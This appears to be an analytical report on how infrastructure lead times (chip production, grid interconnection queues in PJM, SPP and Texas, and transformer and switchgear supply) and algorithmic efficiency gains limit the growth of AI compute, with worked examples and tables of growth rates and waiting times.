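# Infrastructure lead times and algorithmic efficiency as limits on the growth of AI compute

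## The quantities a forecaster has to compare

The growth of AI compute, the computing power used to build and run artificial-intelligence systems, depends on chip factories, buildings and electrical equipment that take months or years to build or deliver. What a developer can do with a given amount of compute also depends on algorithms and training data, which improve so quickly that, by most estimates, the training compute needed for a fixed result falls severalfold each year. A forecast therefore has to combine waits in months, capacities in chips or gigawatts, and growth in multiples per year. Figures that sound alike often measure different things, such as chips sold and chips running, or one year's additions and the whole stock.

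### Units of compute

Developers use compute for training and inference. Training sets a model's internal parameters by running it over large amounts of data. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Because a training run ends, analysts give its size as a total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI models and chips, puts OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) at 3×10^23 FLOP and GPT-4 (2023) at 2×10^25. The largest run on its list, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26.

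Capacity is a rate, measured in operations per second, and AI chips differ widely in speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database compares them in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The total can rise because factories make more chips or faster ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the computing power shipped doubled.

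Peak speed, as listed on a chip's specification sheet, is a poor measure of performance for some kinds of work, such as inference, which also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the combined peak 8-bit operations of all AI chips sold to date had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for running AI agents, which carry a long context through many short steps, had grown 4.6-fold. The second figure is also theoretical. The Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reported that real throughput on Nvidia's GB300 in a test with the language model Kimi K3 was about half of what Li's index predicted. H100-equivalents remain the common unit for forecasts, but they probably understate recent growth in inference capacity.

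Utilities and builders measure data centers in gigawatts. One AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips because servers, networking and cooling also need electricity. A one-gigawatt site therefore holds about half a million chips. The overhead may be larger. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put AI data centers at 29.6 gigawatts worldwide in late 2025, with chips accounting for 11.8 gigawatts.

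The number of H100-equivalents that a gigawatt can power also rises as chips improve. OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity for each year, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts those disclosures into compute. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts and about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, then 1.9 gigawatts and about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The power needed per H100-equivalent fell from about 1.9 kilowatts to 1.1. Because power roughly tripled each year while compute quadrupled, a forecaster who kept using the 2023 ratio would have underestimated OpenAI's later compute.

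### From wafer to powered server

A company such as Nvidia or Google designs a chip and sends the design to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC etches the chips onto silicon wafers using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC joins the processor and memory through advanced packaging. Manufacturers then mount the finished accelerators in servers, and an operator installs the servers in a data center, which needs cooling, a grid connection or its own generators, and transformers and switchgear to deliver power safely. Much of this work can happen in parallel, and a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), chip production grows only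 as fast as its slowest step. Finished chips also go unused if there isn't enough electricity to run them.

### Delays and caps on output

Each link has a lead time, the time from ordering or applying for something to having it in use. A lead time shifts the date at which capacity arrives, but it does not by itself determine the growth rate, which is how much more arrives each year than the year before. A two-year wait for power transformers therefore does not by itself mean that compute must grow slowly.

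An unplanned wait of L years for equipment divides each year's capacity additions by g^L, where g is the yearly growth factor of additions, but does not change g. Suppose data center owners expect to want twice as much new capacity each year as the year before, and equipment takes two years to arrive. Owners who order two years ahead get everything on time, so their additions double every year, just as they would with no wait. Owners who order only when the need arises receive what they needed two years earlier, which is a quarter of what they need now, though their deliveries still double every year. If additions grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, an unplanned two-year wait divides them by 6.25.

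Lead times cause harm mainly when demand differs from the forecast. If demand is double the forecast from year 2 onward, owners get only half of what they want in years 2 and 3, because they had already placed those orders at the old size. The larger orders arrive in year 4, when deliveries jump fourfold, and growth then resumes at its old rate.

However, if suppliers can make only 400 units a year, ordering early affects who gets them but cannot raise the total.

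| Year | Wanted, as forecast | Delivered, two-year wait, ordered ahead | Wanted after the surprise | Delivered after the surprise, two-year wait | Delivered under a cap of 400, no surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 800 | 400 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 400 |
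| 5 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 400 |

By year 5 the capped suppliers deliver an eighth of what buyers want. Real caps are rarely this rigid, since suppliers expand. But if suppliers can expand output by only 50% a year, additions can grow no faster than that, however early buyers order.

The two problems interact. Under the cap in the table, unfilled orders reach 4,400 units by the end of year 5, equal to eleven years of output, and the wait for a new customer grows with the backlog. A long but stable lead time is compatible with any rate of growth, but one that keeps lengthening usually means that orders are arriving faster than they can be filled. Expanding a factory also takes time, so after an unexpected jump in demand, output can be capped until the new capacity opens.

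The jump of 2023 was less constrained than the example would suggest. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Nvidia's revenue from computing products rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after, by Epoch AI's tally. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes much of the AI industry's early speed to existing slack in chip factories, which were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch lines over to AI. That slack shrinks as AI takes up a larger share of the factories' output.

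Buyers now order capacity well ahead. The four largest American cloud and internet companies forecast about $600 billion of capital spending for 2026. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel calculated that this sum would rent nearly 50 gigawatts of capacity for a year. Less than that was going to come online in 2026, so the companies were presumably spending much of the money on capacity for later years.

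Capacity statistics based on chip sales also leave out a smaller delay, the time between a chip's sale and its operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and of weeks by the end of the year. A constant delay would not change the growth rate, but an increase from one quarter to two would cause a one-time reduction of about 25% in running capacity.

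### Effective compute and doubling times

Efficiency is the other half of the comparison. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. If an old method needs 10^25 FLOP to reach some score and a new one needs 2.5×10^24, the gain is 4. A developer who adopts the new method and still uses 10^25 FLOP gets a model that would have needed 4×10^25 FLOP with the old method. The developer's effective compute is therefore 4×10^25 FLOP, which is the physical compute multiplied by the gain over a fixed reference method. Epoch AI calls the multiplier a compute efficiency gain and cautions that this simple picture assumes the gain is the same for small and large training runs.

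Some sources give growth as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time. A doubling time of T months is growth by 2^(12/T) a year; in the other direction, T is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor. Small differences in T compound quickly:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 months | 5.0× | about 3,000× |
| 7 months | 3.3× | about 380× |
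| 8 months | 2.8× | about 180× |
| 9 months | 2.5× | about 100× |
| 12 months | 2.0× | 32× |

One month more or less on the doubling time, between eight and nine, changes a five-year forecast by almost a factor of two.

The yearly growth factors for physical compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply to give the growth in effective compute. If physical compute for training grows 2.5 times a year and efficiency grows an illustrative 3 times, effective compute grows 7.5 times a year and doubles about every four months. If a cap on chips or power then held physical growth to 1.5 times a year, effective compute would still grow 4.5 times a year and double about every five and a half months. Efficiency gains would partly offset the physical slowdown, provided they continued at the same pace when compute grew more slowly.

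### Current growth rates and what they count

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI reported on October 29, 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, measured in H100-equivalents, had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, with data up to late 2025, was 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Both figures measure growth in quarterly sales, though the earlier one is often repeated as growth in total capacity.

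The two growth rates differ mainly because of 2023, when additions grew roughly sixfold. In the quarterly estimates behind the earlier figure, Nvidia's and Google's chips came to about 117,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2023 and about 693,000 a year later, a 5.9-fold increase. Over the following year, sales by all five designers that Epoch AI tracks rose 2.9-fold, from about 0.92 million to 2.7 million. A single trend line through the whole period averages the surge with the steadier growth that followed, so 2.5 is the better base rate for a forecast that starts now, unless the forecaster expects another shock on the scale of ChatGPT.

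It is unclear whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI finds some sign that it has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

The stock of AI compute can grow at a different rate from the yearly additions to it. The two rates are equal under steady exponential growth, but they differ for a while after a surge because the old stock is small relative to what is being added. In 2025 the stock tripled while additions grew by a factor of 2.7, and in the year to mid-2026 the stock grew by a factor of 2.6.

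Frontier training compute has grown faster than either. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest language models, meaning those in the top five by training compute at release, has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. There is some evidence that this trend is a useful guide for forecasts. Extending it from GPT-3 at 4 to 5 times a year gives between 1×10^25 and 3×10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 falls within that range.

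The compute used in single training runs can grow faster than the world's chip supply, partly because it depends on more than the number of chips. Epoch AI found that this compute has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018, with the number of chips per run growing by a factor of 1.7, their speed by 1.4 and the length of the run by 1.5. (These three factors do not multiply exactly to 4.2 because the data have gaps.) Longer runs need no additional chips, but runs cannot keep getting longer forever. Epoch AI expects that when they stop, growth in training compute could slow after 2027 unless developers compensate with more hardware.

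Leading developers have also been taking a growing share of all compute. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock grew threefold. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20% of the compute operating at the end of that year. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies start with a fifth of the total and grow a third faster than the world does, they will hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only slightly faster than the chip supply.

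The figure of 5 times a year also relies on older evidence. Epoch AI has few compute estimates for closed models released after early 2025, and the only large departure from the trend that is publicly known, GPT-5, fell below it. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, each earlier GPT generation was roughly a hundred times larger than the last. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern, but OpenAI trained it with less.

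## Estimating how long a grid connection takes

Before a new data center can draw power from the grid, engineers must study its effect on nearby lines and substations, and the transmission company must strengthen them where necessary. Forecasters often estimate how long this takes from statistics on interconnection queues, the lists of projects waiting for a grid operator's studies and permission to connect. The best-known of these statistics cover power plants, but data centers connect as large loads, which go through a different process.

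### The steps in each queue

The developer of a power plant sends an interconnection request to the regional grid operator or, where there isn't one, to the utility. Engineers there work out which lines and substations the plant would overload, what upgrades would prevent this, and how much the developer should pay. If the developer accepts the bill, the two sides sign an interconnection agreement. Once the plant and the upgrades are built, the plant starts commercial operation. The developer can withdraw at any stage. Engineers may then have to redo the studies for the remaining projects, because the upgrades each project needs depend on which others are connecting.

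A data center developer usually starts with the local utility, and the next step depends on the region. PJM operates the grid in an area that stretches from New Jersey to Illinois and includes Northern Virginia. It has two routes, according to *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), issued by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission in the United States. A utility that already buys transmission service from PJM gives notice of the new load and amends its contract. A customer without such a contract requests service, and PJM studies long-term requests in the same queue as power plants.

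The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains, has a more formal process. New loads of 50 megawatts or more on its high-voltage lines go through up to three extra studies, one of which may test how the site's equipment reacts to very fast electrical disturbances. The main study requires a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit. Once the site has power, it must send live data to the grid operator, allow remote disconnection and change its demand by no more than 20 megawatts a minute. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data center needs 50 minutes to go from zero to full load.

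The two queues affect each other because a region that connects a new data center also needs enough power to supply it. A slow queue for power plants can therefore delay data centers even where the wires are ready. PJM's auction for generating capacity in 2028–29 fell short, and POWER magazine puts the remaining gap at 6.8 gigawatts. New England's grid operator has proposed requiring large customers that want guaranteed service to bring new power supply.

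### Measured waits for power plants

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, publishes *Queued Up*, a yearly survey of the power-plant queues. The 2025 edition (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues) combines data from 56 grid operators and utilities, which cover about 97% of American generating capacity. Among completed plants with usable dates, the median time from interconnection request to commercial operation rose from under two years for those built in 2000–2007 to over four years for those built in 2018–2024.

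| Plants completed in | Median time from request to operation | Median time from agreement to operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | – | 11 months |
| 2008 | 22 months | – |
| 2015 | 36 months | 19 months |
| 2024 | 55 months | 35 months |

The two columns come from different samples, so subtracting one from the other does not give the length of the studies. But they show that much of the delay now comes after the studies end. In California, the typical solar plant built since 2018 took more than four years to start operating after its developer signed an agreement. Rand and colleagues attribute this largely to permits, contracts to sell the power and unfinished transmission lines.

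The laboratory's 2026 edition, which the American Public Power Association summarised in July, puts the median time from request to operation at more than five years for plants completed in 2025. The median time from request to agreement was well over three years. Both figures cover only the regions with available data.

The queue has shrunk from a peak of nearly 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 2,290 a year later and 2,061 at the end of 2025. Developers withdrew more than 750 gigawatts of requests in 2025, mostly for solar, storage and wind, while the gas capacity in the queue grew by 86% to 253 gigawatts. Interconnection.fyi, which supplies the laboratory's data, reports in *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* (2026) that withdrawals were heaviest in the second half of the year. It attributes them partly to the 2025 federal tax law and partly to decision deadlines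 for large groups of projects in two regions.

Four grid operators, including those in Texas and California, also signed agreements for a record amount of capacity in 2025. This will take years to affect the median time to operation, because the median includes only finished plants.

### Biases in the power-plant figures

Developers withdraw most projects before they connect. Of the capacity submitted between 2000 and 2019, 13% was operating by the end of 2024, 77% had been withdrawn, and the rest was still waiting. Developers also later withdrew 43% of the capacity for which they had signed agreements between 2000 and 2021. A median over completed plants therefore leaves out projects whose developers gave up because the wait was too long or the connection cost too much.

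Growth in applications also makes the wait look shorter than it is. Suppose half of all projects take two years and half take six, and developers filed 100 requests in 2018 and 200 in 2022. The plants completed in 2024 would be 50 slow ones from 2018 and 100 fast ones from 2022. Their average wait would be 3.3 years, although the average for each year's applicants is four.

The sample is also uneven. Completion dates are available for 72% of operating plants, but for none in New England or in MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest. Texas, where connections are faster than in most regions, supplied 55% of the plants in the 2024 figure. With a normal regional mix, the national median would probably be longer.

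Other features of the median make it overstate the grid wait. It includes time that developers spent getting permits and finding buyers for their power. It is also dated, since a plant that took five years and opened in 2025 applied in 2020, before most of the current reforms. PJM (2025) expects to finish the first full study cycle under its reformed rules in April 2028, two years after the application deadline, although that cycle contains 715 projects totaling 201.5 gigawatts.

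The typical power plant in these data is also smaller than a large AI data center. Among plants completed from 2010 to 2024, the median wait was 18 months for those below 5 megawatts and 56 months for those of 200 megawatts or more. Size alone would therefore suggest a longer wait for a gigawatt-scale data center, but a data center does not need to find a buyer for its electricity, which would suggest a shorter one. The power-plant median is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

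### Federal and PJM rules for large loads

The rules for large loads are changing quickly, and many of the new ones are still proposals. In October 2025 the US Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider national rules, including whether grid operators could finish studies within 60 days for loads that agree to cut demand when asked. In June 2026 FERC instead sent separate orders to six regional grid operators, telling each to defend its existing rules or propose changes. All six filed proposals in November. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), the proposals use similar tools, such as larger deposits and interruptible service, but differ so much in detail that developers should assess projects region by region.

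PJM's proposal would change waiting times the most. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) describes a process that would study power plants and large loads together and take one year instead of the currently projected two. Applicants would also have to provide money and proof of readiness earlier, to discourage speculative applications. The current study cycle has to progress further first, so PJM expects to open the first application window in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

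FERC may not approve PJM's new proposal as written. In October, it rejected most of PJM's earlier plan to curtail large loads that came without matching new generation, because the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM has asked for a decision on the new proposal by mid-March 2027.

### The Texas queue

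Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), and FERC's orders on large loads do not cover it. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, sets the rules for loads of 75 megawatts or more. An applicant has to control a site, make a financial commitment and disclose any similar request elsewhere in the state before ERCOT will study the project, according to POWER magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026).

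The last requirement is needed because one planned data center can appear in the queue several times. Walton (2026) reported in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* that Texas had 438 gigawatts of large-load requests in June 2026, when regulators approved a new group study called Batch Zero. By late July the total was 474 gigawatts, more than five times ERCOT's record demand. About 90% of the requests came from data centers.

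ERCOT then sorted the applicants. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the results from September:

| ERCOT's classification | Projects | Gigawatts | Share of gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier ("base load") | 204 | 66.4 | 13% |
| Second tier ("studied load") | 158 | 127.9 | 26% |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 | 61% |

Even the top tier equals almost three-quarters of the state's record demand, and its places are conditional. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." A forecast of Texas demand should therefore start from 66 gigawatts or less. Dividing the full queue by what Texas can connect each year would greatly overstate the wait, because most projects will drop out.

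Deposits remove some speculators, but they are small next to the cost of AI computing. Most large loads had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by July 24 to enter Batch Zero, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That comes to $50 million for a one-gigawatt site. Dwarkesh Patel's rental estimate works out to about $12 billion a year per gigawatt of AI capacity, so the deposit equals about a day and a half of rent. The deposit is a large sum for a landowner hoping to attract a tenant but a minor expense for a company that has already ordered chips.

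On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the connection process, and ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day. Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* reports that ERCOT also stopped authorizing data centers to start drawing power until it had verified them. The directive exempted sites that generate all their own power and sites under construction that already had approval to connect, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026).

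National Law Review found no sign by November 28 that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections. State officials had allowed environmental permits to resume that month, which led to reports that the freeze was over. ERCOT plans to finish the audit by December 10 and present it to regulators a week later. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) notes that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centers when she takes office. A developer who applies in Texas now has missed the July deadline for Batch Zero and cannot yet know when a later study will begin, so any estimate of the wait there would depend mostly on guesses about politics.

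### Connecting on condition of cutting demand

Grid planners size power lines and generating capacity for the hours when demand is highest, so part of that equipment is idle in most other hours. A data center that agrees to cut its demand when the grid is most strained can use this idle capacity, and it may be able to connect before the transmission company finishes the upgrades needed for guaranteed service.

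The capacity this frees depends on how far the site can cut its demand. Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) gives the example of a 1,000-megawatt load beside a 900-megawatt power plant. If the site limits what it takes from the grid to 100 megawatts, PJM has to plan transmission and generating capacity for only those 100 megawatts. A region can't keep adding flexible sites indefinitely on these terms, because each one fills some of the idle hours and operators would have to interrupt the next one more often.

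Data on power plants suggest that accepting interruptions does not by itself shorten the wait. Outside Texas, plants can request a basic service that delivers their power only when the lines have room. Rand and colleagues found that requests for it since 2010 took an average of 35 months to reach an agreement, compared with about 36 for full service, a statistically insignificant difference. In Texas the average was about 23 months. Texas connects new plants without requiring upgrades to the wider network and reduces their output when lines are full. Other differences between the regions may explain part of the gap, but the comparison suggests that accepting interruptions saves time mainly when the grid operator also drops or postpones the upgrades.

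PJM's new services for large loads would do this. In June 2026 FERC upheld its order requiring PJM to offer them to loads beside power plants, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). PJM's November proposal would extend them to large loads more widely. One is an interim service that a site can use while the transmission company builds its upgrades. Another guarantees power up to a fixed limit, as in the example above, and a third guarantees none. Under the proposal, customers would have to show that they can reduce demand within five minutes of an instruction. A first failure would suspend the service for 120 days, and a second would end it.

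SPP offers an interim service that lasts up to seven years and gives customers time to secure generation and complete upgrades. It has also proposed a service that would cut sites' grid power to zero whenever the local electricity price exceeds $25 per megawatt-hour.

Occasional power interruptions cost an AI operator much less than a delayed grid connection. A gigawatt of AI capacity that rents for $12 billion a year earns about $1.4 million an hour. Losing 100 hours a year would cost about $140 million, or roughly 1% of the annual rent, and less if batteries or backup generators kept some of the chips running. A one-year delay could cost the full $12 billion, although the operator might be able to install the chips elsewhere in the meantime.

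The penalties are a bigger risk, since a 120-day suspension would cost about $4 billion in lost rent. SPP's price-based service looks like a poor fit for AI because the operator would have to shut down at prices it would be willing to pay. At $25 per megawatt-hour, the electricity costs less than 2% of what the chips could earn.

### Estimating the wait for a data center applying to PJM now

PJM is a useful case because, by one industry estimate that FERC cites, its region may host as much as 70% of future American data center development. Suppose a developer applies in December 2026 to connect a one-gigawatt site.

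If FERC approves PJM's new process on schedule, the developer can enter the first window in late November 2027 and get results about a year later. The total wait from now would be about 24 months, the same as PJM currently projects, because the developer would spend the year saved by faster studies waiting for the window to open. A utility that adds the load to its existing contract might get an answer sooner, especially where the local grid has spare capacity.

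The time after the studies is harder to estimate. The 35-month median for power plants is a reasonable pessimistic figure, since it includes delays that a data center would avoid. The middle case below assumes one year of construction for modest upgrades.

| Type of connection | Studies, including the wait for a window | Further wait for upgrades | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptible, with the site's own connection already built | 24 months | None | 2 years |
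| Guaranteed, with modest upgrades | 24 months | 12 months (assumed) | 3 years |
| Guaranteed, with upgrades as slow as for the median power plant | 24 months | 35 months | About 5 years |

Three years is a sensible central estimate, with a range of two to five. Using the "more than five years" figure from the 2026 edition of *Queued Up* would treat the slow end of this range as typical. The wait could exceed five years if the site needs a major new transmission line or if PJM cannot find enough generation. SPP's seven-year limit on interim service suggests that regulators think waits could last that long.

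Late delivery of power transformers could add to any of these totals, and on-site gas generation could let the data center start before its grid connection is ready. The estimate applies only to PJM. Rules differ so much even between American regions that the estimate would be a poor guide to waits in other countries.

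## Estimating how long transformers, switchgear and gas turbines take

After a transmission company agrees to connect a data center, the developer and the utility still have to buy the equipment that carries the power. Electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of a data center's cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, but one late part can halt the whole project. A developer who generates power on site can avoid some of this delay, but has to wait for turbines or engines instead.

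### Equipment between the power line and the server

A gigawatt-scale data center takes power from transmission lines at hundreds of thousands of volts, but its server racks typically need a few hundred. At the site's substation, high-voltage circuit breakers cut the current if something fails, and power transformers lower the voltage to tens of thousands of volts. Medium-voltage switchgear, a set of switches, breakers and fuses in metal cabinets, divides the supply into many circuits. Pad-mount transformers, which sit on concrete slabs beside the building, lower the voltage again. Inside, batteries keep the servers running until backup generators start, and distribution units feed each row of racks.

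A site needs far more pad-mount transformers than power transformers. If a power transformer can carry 250 megawatts and a pad-mount transformer 2.5 megawatts, a one-gigawatt site needs four power transformers and 400 pad-mount transformers, plus spares.

Generator step-up transformers raise the voltage of a power plant's output for transmission. A data center that buys its power from the grid doesn't need one, so the lead time for these transformers isn't a good estimate of how long the data center will wait for its own equipment. A shortage of them can still delay the new power plants that would supply it.

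### Reading the survey averages

Many of the lead times quoted for the United States come from Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm that surveys the market and sells the results. The table combines the firm's figures from Chopra and Boucher's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times*, Boucher's *The challenge of growing electricity demand in the US* and Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025).

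| Period | Average lead time for power transformers |
|---|---|
| 2021 | about 50 weeks |
| First quarter of 2022 | 78 weeks |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | 127 weeks |
| 2024 | 120 weeks |
| First quarter of 2025 | 138 weeks |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 128 weeks |

The wait more than doubled between 2021 and 2023, then stayed between about 120 and 140 weeks for the next year and a half.

In the second quarter of 2025, lead times were 143 weeks for generator step-up transformers, 44 weeks for switchgear and 46 weeks for three-phase pad-mount transformers. Pad-mount transformers had taken 30 weeks in the previous quarter. High-voltage circuit breakers averaged 151 weeks in late 2023, more than double the wait a year earlier, but that figure is now three years old.

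Lead times vary widely around these averages. Wood Mackenzie groups them by type of equipment, not by voltage or size. Chopra and Boucher put the range for large units in 2024 at 80 to 210 weeks, or about one and a half to four years. The averages also rely on manufacturers' promised delivery times. A power transformer ordered in mid-2025 with a 128-week lead time would not arrive until late 2027, so nobody can yet check whether manufacturers kept to that schedule.

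The 128-week figure comes from a 2025 survey, but *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) described it in August as what buyers face now. Several recent articles give the same number because they repeat that survey.

Newer evidence is mixed. In April 2026 Wood Mackenzie put lead times for data center equipment at 18 to 36 months (Marshall, 2026, *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B*). Waits for substation units rose from roughly 140 weeks in 2023 to more than 160 in 2026, according to *The Equipment Doesn’t Wait for the Approval*, an August newsletter from the consultancy Simple Thread. Electrifying Canada's *Securing Canada’s Grid Equipment Supply Chains* (2026) gives two to four years for large power transformers.

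Rystad Energy, another research firm, finds shorter waits. Its *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* puts them at over 12 months for most power transformers and over 24 months for the largest. Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing* reports Rystad's view that waits may already have peaked for some products and regions, partly because buyers are turning to manufacturers in Turkey, China, South Korea and India. American buyers may benefit less because they face tariffs and restrictions on Chinese equipment.

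For an American data center ordering in December 2026, 30 months is a reasonable central estimate of the wait for a large power transformer, with a range of one to four years. Switchgear and pad-mount units probably take 12 to 18 months. Two to three years is a cautious guess for high-voltage breakers, because the published evidence is old.

Waits for the largest units may never fall to a year. Tom's Hardware reports that high-power units typically took 24 to 30 months even before 2020. Wood Mackenzie's average for 2021 was about 50 weeks, but the two figures probably cover different mixes of sizes.

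### Why factories expand slowly

A new transformer assembly plant can't produce more than its supply of materials and parts allows. The core of a power transformer is made of grain-oriented electrical steel, which magnetises easily in one direction. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only US producer of this steel, according to National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*. Manufacturers also need copper wire of particular specifications, and bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through the transformer's metal tank. *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Sonal Patel, 2026) reports two-year waits for bushings.

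Labor is another limit. Manufacturers say they can't find enough skilled workers to wind the copper coils, dry the insulation and test each unit at high voltage. Customers often specify their own designs, so factories often can't repeat the last job or build units for stock.

Manufacturers also worry about building too much capacity. Chopra and Boucher note that a new factory can take decades to break even, and manufacturers already profit from full order books at high prices. Benjamin Boucher of Wood Mackenzie told Channel Dive in 2026 that some manufacturers wondered whether the data center boom was "a short-lived bubble." The market for pole-top transformers, the small units on utility poles, shows why they are cautious. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* describes how utilities stockpiled these units in 2022 and 2023, then ordered fewer, and lead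 times fell.

Even so, manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion to North American plants since 2023, according to POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. The main projects include:

| Company and site | Product | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| HD Hyundai Electric, Alabama | Power transformers | 30% more US output by 2026 |
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte, North Carolina | Large power transformers | Early 2027 |
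| Eaton, South Carolina | Three-phase transformers | 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy, South Boston, Virginia | Large power transformers | 2028 |

A new plant takes time to reach full output after it opens. GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines and grid equipment, finds that new machines in its turbine factories take six to 12 months to reach planned output. Power-transformer plants probably have a similar delay.

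Imports accounted for an estimated 80% of US power transformers in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Power transformers and distribution transformers will face supply deficits*. If American factories raised their output by half while imports stayed the same, total supply would rise by only 10%.

The shortage may shift from power transformers to pad-mount units. Wood Mackenzie expects the yearly US shortfall of power transformers to shrink from about 7,400 in 2025 to 1,100 in 2030, while the shortfall of three-phase pad-mount units grows from about 27,500 to 43,700. A data center needs hundreds of pad-mount units, so a forecast that tracks only power transformers could miss this shortage.

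### How the backlog determines the wait

If a manufacturer fills orders in sequence, the wait for a new order is the backlog divided by yearly output. A manufacturer with 1,000 unfilled orders that makes 400 units a year would take 2.5 years to fill a new one, or about 130 weeks, which is close to the survey average for power transformers.

| Situation | Unfilled orders | Yearly output | Wait for a new order |
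|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 400 | 2.5 years |
| A new factory adds 100 units a year | 1,000 | 500 | 2.0 years |
| Worried buyers place 250 duplicate orders | 1,250 | 400 | 3.1 years |
| Both happen | 1,250 | 500 | 2.5 years |

The new factory cuts the wait by six months once it is running. If it opens a year from now, someone ordering today waits 2.2 years, because the first 400 orders are filled at the old rate and the other 600 at the new one.

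Duplicate orders can hide this improvement completely. In the last row, manufacturers have increased output by a quarter, but the quoted wait is the same as at the start. When buyers cancel their duplicates, the wait drops to two years at once, without any further increase in output. Lead times can therefore fall much faster than factories can expand, and a forecaster who extends a rising trend may fail to predict the fall.

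When demand stays above output, the wait keeps growing. If customers order 500 units a year and factories make 400, the backlog grows by 100 units a year, which adds three months to the wait for new buyers each year. The wait for power transformers was roughly stable from late 2023 to mid-2025, which suggests that output was growing about as fast as the backlog.

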